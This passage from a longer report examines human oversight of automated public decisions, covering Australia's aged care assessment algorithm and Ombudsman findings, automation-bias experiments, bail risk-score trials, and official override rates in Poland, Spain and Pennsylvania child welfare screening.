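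The aged care writer Liao notes that requests had risen nearly sixfold in a year. This suggests more dissatisfaction, though publicity about the IAT probably also encouraged people to make them.

The people who ask for a review are self-selected. They know that a higher level exists, believe they should have it, and have the energy or family help to write a letter within 28 days. Wrong decisions should therefore be more common among them than among everyone else. But people with dementia and no relatives nearby are likely to be missing, and the formula may treat them worst. People who received too much funding have no reason to complain.

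These gaps leave a very wide range of possible error rates. Suppose 100,000 people received a decision, 800 asked for a review, and 13% of the reviews succeeded. If everyone who received a wrong decision asked for a review, there were about 100 errors, or 0.1% of all decisions. If decisions were wrong just as often for the people who didn't ask, there were 13,000 errors.

The review figures are also weak evidence about whether the formula is sound. A reviewer has to apply the same Act and rules as the delegate, so a changed decision probably means that someone corrected an answer or reassessed the person. That supports the department's claim about faulty input in those cases. But an affirmed decision may mean only that the answers were accurate and the algorithm produced the intended level. The reviewer will affirm such a result even if the formula is wrong.

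### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, opened an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

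The Ombudsman published the results on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

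The Ombudsman said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, the official who wrote the email of 19 October 2025 had said that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The two statements are compatible because the department could look up the equations at any time, but an older person who wanted to challenge a result could not. On 6 October 2026, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

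In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The Ombudsman's findings are about how the department ran and explained the system. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received the wrong one, so the findings do not show that the IAT makes more mistakes than the assessors whose decisions were overruled. The department has not shown that the IAT makes fewer. In a fair test, several experienced clinicians would independently assess the same people without seeing the algorithm's result, and researchers would compare the algorithm's level with the levels the clinicians chose. The test would also show how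 much the clinicians disagreed with one another, which bears directly on the government's case for consistency.

The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which in government usage does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

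### Parliament and the exceptional-circumstances route

The Senate had already passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill in mid-2026. The Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock co-sponsored it, and the Labor government opposed it. Aged Care Insite reports that the bill would let qualified assessors overturn an outcome if they think the IAT has underestimated a person's needs or priority.

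On that description, assessors could raise a result but not lower it. This protects older people from a cautious assessor as well as from the algorithm, but overrides could only increase costs. If some assessors are much more willing than others to raise results, the old regional differences would partly return.

A bill needs a majority in both houses, and Labor controls the House of Representatives. The campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments* accuses the government of blocking the bill there. The law had not changed by October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

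The Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, responded to the bill by promising a mechanism of his own (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The opposition said that only legislation could guarantee human review. On 18 August the Senate backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the IAT, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). The motion put political pressure on the government but did not bind it.

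In an interim report, a Senate committee has since called for immediate changes to the law to let assessors override the algorithm, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and for higher costs. Scoring can delay care by giving someone too low a priority, but the algorithm is not the only cause of delays. About 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before the override ended, and they waited an average of 53.5 days before the IAT could score them.

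The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year. Access to the review route will depend largely on what counts as exceptional. Someone with a rare combination of illnesses may well qualify. But if the formula undervalues a common condition, thousands of people will get the same wrong result, and none of them will look exceptional. The Ombudsman's test, whether the outcome is clinically inappropriate, would cover them.

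### Disability plans and the tribunal

Australia is doing something similar with the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which gives disabled people individual budgets for support. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* describes how the scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after an assessment of the person's needs. Parliament provided the legal basis in 2024 by amending the scheme's Act so that the total budget can be calculated from the assessment using a method set out in a legislative instrument.

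Staff will still approve these budgets but reportedly cannot edit them. The agency that runs the scheme can argue that a person still makes every decision because staff approve the budgets, and that a common method treats similar people alike. Aged care gives reason to doubt the first argument, because delegates there also approve every result.

Under the older kind of plan, staff decide which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for the person. Someone who disagrees can seek internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that reconsiders the merits of federal decisions. The tribunal can normally uphold a decision, vary it, replace it with its own or send it back. If the agency funded 12 hours of help a week and the tribunal finds that the person needs 20, it can order 20.

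Under the new plans, the tribunal can reportedly only send the case back for another needs assessment. Someone could therefore win the appeal and still get the same 12 hours. A second assessment could correct something the first assessor missed, such as seizures at night. But if the method gives too little money for seizures, using it again may produce the same budget. The person could appeal again, but the tribunal could only order a third assessment.

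One argument for this limit is that trained assessors may judge support needs better than tribunal members. Another is that if the tribunal set budgets one by one, it could bring back the differences between similar people that the method is meant to remove. But the limit leaves no office that can restore the person's funding directly. Until the new assessment is complete, they may have to manage on a budget that the tribunal has found to be wrong.

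Aged care applicants can likewise be unable to get a result changed, even if the tribunal keeps its full powers. The tribunal can replace a delegate's decision, but it generally has only the delegate's powers, and the delegate could not choose a different level. A court can decide whether the rules are lawful and whether the delegate followed them, but not how much home care somebody needs.

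## Do people notice when the computer is wrong?

Australia's aged care delegates are not allowed to replace a result they think is wrong. Officials who have that power can use it only if they notice the mistake. Agency records are poor evidence of whether they do, because often nobody knows what the right answer was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes the same difficulty for anyone trying to prove in law that an overseer deferred too much. They would need to know what the outcome would have been without the bias, which is often disputed, and for now expert testimony seems to be the only workable evidence. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves, or by randomly choosing who sees the computer's advice and comparing the results.

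### Trusting the computer too much or too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. Officials make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, for example by suspending a payment because the system flagged it. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm, for example by overlooking an underpayment. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a computer.

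*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured errors of commission among the general public and at West Point, the US Military Academy. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to follow wrong advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% at West Point. The experiment did not test errors of omission. Participants also answered before they saw the advice, whereas a benefits official usually sees the computer's proposal first.

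When most of the computer's results are right, reviewers who distrust it can do as much damage as reviewers who defer to it. Suppose the hypothetical agency's reviewers had time to check all 10,000 proposed suspensions, and rejected half of the 800 wrong ones and 5% of the 9,200 correct ones. They would fix 400 mistakes and make 460 new ones, so the share of correct results would fall from 92% to 91.4%. To break even, a reviewer must be 11.5 times as likely to reject a wrong suspension as a correct one. The agency might still want these reviewers, since wrongly losing a payment is usually worse than wrongly keeping one. But most experiments measure accuracy, which counts the two mistakes equally.

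Attention also fades when a system is nearly always right. In a 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants handled other tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed far more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that this happens when other tasks compete for attention, that experts are as prone to it as novices, and that simple practice does not prevent it. An official with many other tasks is in much the same position. If only one proposal in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer who spent 4.2 minutes on each would see a wrong one about once every 70 hours of work.

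The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. People who thought well of AI also corrected fewer errors, though the experimenters could not assign those attitudes at random. Requiring officials to give written reasons for each override probably also makes them less likely to correct errors.

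### What the older experiments found

In a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, 554 online workers predicted how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, report that people who saw the score predicted better than those who did not, but significantly worse than the score alone. The score reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. Participants could not judge how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were. In another 2019 laboratory study covered in the review, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

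Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can correct it, and summarise the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict other people's maths scores from short profiles. Each student could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The estimates were almost identical, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average.

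When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% of those who delegated chose the model. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did adjust a bad one, they tended to change it by less. An overseer who behaves like this cannot be relied on to stop the worst errors. However, the students had only a short profile to work from, so they could not easily tell that an estimate was 40 points too high. An official with a payslip in the file might be able to.

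In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published experiments with citizens and public officials in the Netherlands. Participants considered a decision about teachers' contracts, with a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first study, 605 citizens followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second study, with 904 citizens, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

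Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. They suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last. Their test of automation bias was also narrow, because people who trusted the algorithm and the expert equally would pass it even if they trusted both too much.

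In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Working together tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make it worse when the AI was better. A likely reason is that someone who knows the task well can also tell when to ignore the AI's advice.

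Later work suggests that the choice of participants explains some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Several of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting reoffending, and these workers often try to finish as many tasks as possible. The few of the nine that used experts on realistic work found a much weaker bias. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate the problem, although experts who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than usual.

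### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to pay back.

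The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI left both out, which made it somewhat less accurate. In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose one from each pair, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly gave 460 of them no AI, 474 the fair one and 477 the generic one, and warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

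Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those without an AI tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

The advice had this effect even though people followed it only loosely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. In this experiment, discrimination in the advice still affected decisions when people rejected about 45% of clear recommendations, a rate that an agency might cite as proof of vigorous oversight.

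Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion and overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own prejudices, but their data support only part of this. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices, but no more with an AI than without one. This is more reassuring than the result of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second study, because it suggests that the advice did not amplify existing prejudices.

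The participants were not public officials, and they had only a few euros at stake. The EDPS cites a finding about loyalty to the company, which comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, not from the choices of all 1,411 participants.

In a University of Washington hiring experiment with 528 participants, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people followed biased advice much more closely. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race. Without biased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, but they followed a biased system up to 90% of the time. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could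 follow the AI without choosing anyone visibly worse. Many of the JRC's pairs differed in education, income or interview score, which gave participants a reason to disagree.

### A randomised trial with American judges

Hardly any controlled evidence comes from officials deciding real cases. The main exception is a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA is a score based on an arrested person's age and criminal history. It leads to a recommendation either to release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the trial randomly selected the first hearings at which the judge saw the PSA.

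In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They could not count how often judges demanded bail unnecessarily, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. Among people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond, the judge either correctly grants one (a true negative) or unnecessarily demands bail (a false positive). In each group, therefore:

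true negatives + false positives = people who would cause no trouble

Because cases were randomly chosen to come with a score, true negatives and false positives should add up to the same share of both groups. Any rise in true negatives must then mean an equal fall in false positives. True negatives are visible in court records, so researchers can calculate that fall without knowing which individuals benefited. For example, if judges correctly granted signature bonds to 60% of all arrested people without the PSA and 63% with it, the PSA would have reduced unnecessary bail by three percentage points.

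The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation. In the "without" column, the researchers calculated the recommendation but the judge never saw it.

| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
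| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the PSA 75.5% of the time after seeing it and 69.9% of the time without seeing it, so the advice accounts for only about 5.6 percentage points of the agreement. The 75.5% figure alone would overstate how much the judge deferred to the PSA.

Despite those extra agreements, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary bail. A large language model also did worse than the judge. These results only partly fit the pattern that Vaccaro and her co-authors found, because the human was better than the computer but the combination was no better than the human alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) looked separately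 at the judge's overrides of the PSA and concluded that they were not necessarily correct.

The trial's final report reached a similar conclusion about outcomes. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of that report, found that the PSA moved decisions modestly in the direction it recommended. Among people with a high score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. New criminal activity followed in 28% of all cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the PSA made the judge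 more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

Griffin and colleagues suggest that the lack of effect was probably because the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and because cash bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that the choice of bail could change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. A judge may be right to ignore a weak score, so the trial cannot show what the same judge would do with a score that was usually right.

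A second trial, in Utah, ran under conditions closer to those of a benefits office. The judge worked alone from online files, with neither the arrested person nor a lawyer present. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four counties. The judges were harsher than the PSA. Among all cases decided without seeing the PSA, they imposed cash bail against its recommendation to release in 52.7%. When they saw the PSA, the share was 46.1%.

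Whether that change was an improvement depends on how much harm bail does. If unnecessary bail is treated as a serious harm, decisions made with the PSA tend to be better. If it is treated as a minor one, the comparison can be ambiguous or favour judges without the PSA. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge does not intervene, but not whether intervening would help. Two people can have the same score even though bail would prevent a crime by one and make no difference to the other.

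Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research on judges shows no sign of over-reliance on automated scores. That seems right for the few American tools researchers have studied well, but it may not apply to benefits decisions. A judge setting bail has to forecast someone's behaviour, and no document in the file can prove the forecast wrong. Many benefits decisions depend on facts that already exist, such as last month's wages. An official who checks should find an error more easily than a judge could, but may also have less reason to check a figure that looks like a plain fact.

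### Checking a summary that a language model wrote

In all these experiments, the computer gave people a number, a grade or a recommendation. A general-purpose language model can instead read the case file and write the summary the official relies on. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use the example of policing to argue that human review then stops making sense.

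Relins and Birks contrast language models with narrow tools, where the person and the computer do different jobs. A narrow tool produces a score with a known error rate. The officer uses knowledge the tool lacks to decide whether the score makes sense in context, and does not check the calculation. A language model instead takes over the analysis the officer would have done. To find an error in it, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the model was unnecessary, or work it out independently, which repeats the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that an agency can get the full time saving only by relaxing its oversight.

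Reading a language model's explanation of its output doesn't reliably help a police officer spot errors, because research has shown that these explanations often don't reflect what actually determined the output. Fluent text also reads like a colleague's work, and an officer may judge it by how well argued it is. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of these models until researchers have developed ways to test them for specific police tasks.

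Omissions are especially hard to notice. Suppose a model summarizes a 60-page disability file in one page and leaves out a consultant's letter about seizures. Every sentence in the summary may be true, but an official who reads only the summary cannot tell that the letter is missing.

The argument is weaker for errors in what the summary does include. Suppose reading the file takes an hour, and the summary makes 15 factual claims with page references that each take a minute to check. The official can then check them all in 15 minutes. This would catch a misread date or a wrong income figure, but not the missing letter. An agency can save time this way, as long as it does not treat the check as a full review.

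Some evidence suggests that people can do better than Relins and Birks expect. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write criticisms of summaries, and people who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people without them. However, the texts were short, and a critic model may miss the same things as the model that wrote the summary. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine also note that millions of users have easily spotted factual errors in the output of models like ChatGPT, though nobody can count the errors those users missed.

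*Confirmation bias* (2025) is less encouraging. In its two studies, people judged the output of an AI system they knew was usually but not always right, and the paper concludes that giving them useful help is difficult. A more direct test of the policing argument would remove important facts from some summaries, give officials the summaries along with the full files, and record how many omissions they found and how long it took.

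### Which aids help people find errors

Explanations have a poor record of helping people notice a computer's mistakes. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. In the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. Selten and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not increase Dutch police officers' trust in a mock predictive policing system, and that officers followed its advice when it matched what they already thought. In the JRC experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so users of the generic AI could see that it marked women down.

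An explanation aimed at a specific problem may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness made mock parole decisions fairer. The experiment used how often participants agreed with the AI as an imperfect measure of automation bias.

Making people think before they accept advice has produced better results. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists deliberate thinking as a possible remedy, along with giving users accurate expectations of the system. It adds that users' first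 experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations between groups and traits.

Changes to the screen can make oversight more bearable without necessarily making it more accurate. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive. A filter for choosing conversations made it more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community, but they still could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. The study had no control group and did not measure how many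 errors the tutors caught.

Training is also unproven as a remedy. West Point's lower rate of automation bias could equally be due to its training or its admissions. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent the bias. Participants in the JRC's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The JRC's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) takes up both ideas and recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment tested neither remedy. None of these experiments compared officials who had four minutes for a benefits case with officials who had 20, although an overworked caseworker would probably ask for extra time before any other aid.

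## How often do officials depart from the computer in practice?

Polish job counsellors, who had about five minutes per person, changed the computer's result in fewer than one case in 100. Child welfare staff in Pennsylvania, who could look up a family's records themselves, rejected about a third of the computer's strongest recommendations. These figures come without the control groups of an experiment, but they reflect what officials did in their everyday work, under the usual pressure.

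### Poland's unemployment profiles

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a computer program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their supposed employment potential. Profile I was for those with the highest potential. People in profile II, the middle group, had access to the widest range of help. About a third of the unemployed were placed in profile III. They had no right to the regular job programmes, and local offices rarely ran the special ones meant for them, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

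The program used fixed rules to score the answers to 24 questions. It filled in eight answers, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, from existing records. A counsellor covered the other 16 questions in an interview and ticked the answers on a screen that the unemployed person could not see. The counsellor could then accept the profile or change it.

According to ministry figures from 2015, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 172, though 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each, so one or two changes per caseload would produce roughly the 0.58% rate. In a later count, the share of profiles changed was still below 4%.

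Changing a profile took more work than accepting it because the counsellor had to type a justification. The screen also displayed a green warning that the system registered every change, so the ministry could check it later. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to cover. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

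Counsellors rarely changed the program's results, even though its method was flawed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and relied on a formula fitted to assumptions made in advance. The ministry wanted about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and adjusted the scoring to get close to that split. Counsellors who accepted every result were therefore treating a budget decision as an assessment of the person.

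Counsellors also influenced results without changing the profile. Homelessness was not among the 22 listed reasons for being unable to find work, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Such an answer could alter the score, but the system would not count it as an override. The rate of 0.58% therefore understates how much counsellors shaped the results. Their influence did not necessarily protect people from the computer. Some counsellors made sure homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score, and the ministry's handbook allowed a change when someone's attitude did not seem to match their answers.

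The Polish government withdrew the program in 2019. Poland's Supreme Audit Office had found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 80% of job centres had told the government that the program needed to change. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which personal data the program used.

### Spain's domestic violence scores

Spain's VioGén system, which the Interior Ministry launched in 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. A police officer answers a set questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the police provide. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the computer's level in about 95% of cases.

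Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, so the 5% of cases they changed excludes every case in which they thought the score was too high. The rule favours caution, since an officer cannot take protection away from a woman by overriding the system. But she depends on the officer to notice when a low score is wrong, and the 5% figure does not show how many low scores were wrong. In 2025 the ministry began replacing the system with a new version, VioGén 2, so the older figure may not describe what officers do now.

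### Child welfare calls in Pennsylvania

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending a social worker to investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a learned model that produced a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score reached 18, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

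Some of the tool's database queries then failed and returned zeros instead of the real data, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have set up such a test on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, including some from before the tool was introduced.

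Staff screened in 66% of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 34%. They overrode wrong labels more often, but still screened in 57% of those calls.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls they investigated, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests staff had good reasons for ignoring many of the low scores, though nobody knows what social workers would have found if they had investigated the calls that staff screened out.

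De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the underlying records was a key reason. The tool might miss a family's history because a query returned zero, but staff could read that history in the county's database. Staff had also heard the caller and had experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. They are also unsure whether displaying the tool's inputs would have helped, because staff might have spotted the zeros or might have trusted the display and stopped checking the database.

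The tool affected decisions. Before staff had it, they screened in 58% of the calls that would have received a mandatory label with correct data, and afterwards they screened in 71%. Staff would therefore have agreed with most of these labels without the tool, much as the Wisconsin judge often agreed with a score he had not seen.

Cheng and co-authors (2022) studied the same tool and concluded that staff had reduced a racial disparity in its recommendations. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the share of children screened in, excluding calls where staff had no choice.

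| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The original conclusion still holds after the correction, but the first row limits what it means. The gap in staff decisions was 7.8 points before the tool arrived and 7.1 points afterwards, so staff mainly prevented the tool from widening an existing disparity. The tool also never decided alone, and following it automatically would have meant investigating many more children of both races, even though the county was already investigating about as many families as it had staff for.

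The correction did reverse another result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but in the corrected analysis it was two points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. They also doubt the comparison is fair, because staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

In some places, staff may use the score to correct their own judgment. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of children with low scores. This may be because the score prompted workers to compare a low-risk Black child with other low-risk children.

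Allegheny County has since fixed the faulty queries, and it introduced a second version of the model in late 2018. The 34% override rate comes from the first version and from staff who had mostly learned the job without it.

### The cost of disagreeing

Research on over-reliance has mostly looked for psychological causes. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025, *Journal of European Social Policy*) argues that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shape how well frontline staff can oversee a system. Its evidence comes from the same Polish program, so it helps explain the low rate there but does not add a second case. Allegheny's staff worked under quite different conditions, since their job was to judge each call and they had the training and records to do so.

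In both places, an official who disagreed with the computer could face an extra step, though in Allegheny only when screening out a call with the mandatory label. If the hypothetical agency, where reviewers have 4.2 minutes per case, asked for written reasons that took ten minutes, each override would use up the time for more than two other cases. A reviewer with a full queue might reasonably save overrides for the most obvious mistakes.

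Caseworkers in a Dutch city may face a similar burden. They use Avola, a fixed-rule program that applies welfare law to an applicant's data and recommends whether to find them eligible. The city's public register of algorithms emphasises that the caseworker makes the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined that claim with eight people from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman and civil society groups.

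One civil society participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers might be short of time, the participant said, and might have to justify any departure from Avola in a report that quality assurance staff would check. The study included no caseworkers and gives no override rate, so this is an informed concern about Avola and not an observation of how caseworkers use it. In Poland, counsellors did work under a rule that required them to justify departures.

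Quality checks can make the problem worse if they cover only the cases where an official departed from the computer. Such checks can find wrong overrides but not wrong acceptances, so an official who accepts everything will have a perfect record. The agency could remove this advantage by also asking for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases, though that would take time from the same staff.

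Targets can also discourage officials from correcting the computer, even when nobody mentions overrides. Polish job centres earned extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, if more of their clients found work. Counsellors might meet a client in profile II as often as once a week, but one in profile III only twice a year. One counsellor saw not having to "take care of" people in profile III as a big advantage. Moving a client from profile III to profile II would have meant more meetings with someone less likely to improve the office's results.

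Training matters partly because a new system changes the job. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare, notes that automation often shifts caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. Officials who spend several years entering data and accepting results may lose the skills they need to find a mistake. A course on how the software works would not replace the practice Allegheny's staff had in reading case files.

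Officials may also check less if they believe that a fixed-rule program simply applies the law, a possibility De Troya and colleagues raise for Avola. A program can apply the right rule to the wrong facts, for example if the population register still lists a partner who moved out months ago. A caseworker who checks only whether Avola followed the law would miss this error, but could catch it by asking the applicant about the partner.

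### What the same override rate can hide

Poland's 0.58%, Spain's 5% and Allegheny's 34% can't be used to rank the quality of oversight, because they measure different things. Poland's figure covers all profiles, Spain's covers changes in one direction, and Allegheny's covers only the calls with the strongest recommendation. Even two agencies that count in the same way can have the same rate and very different results.

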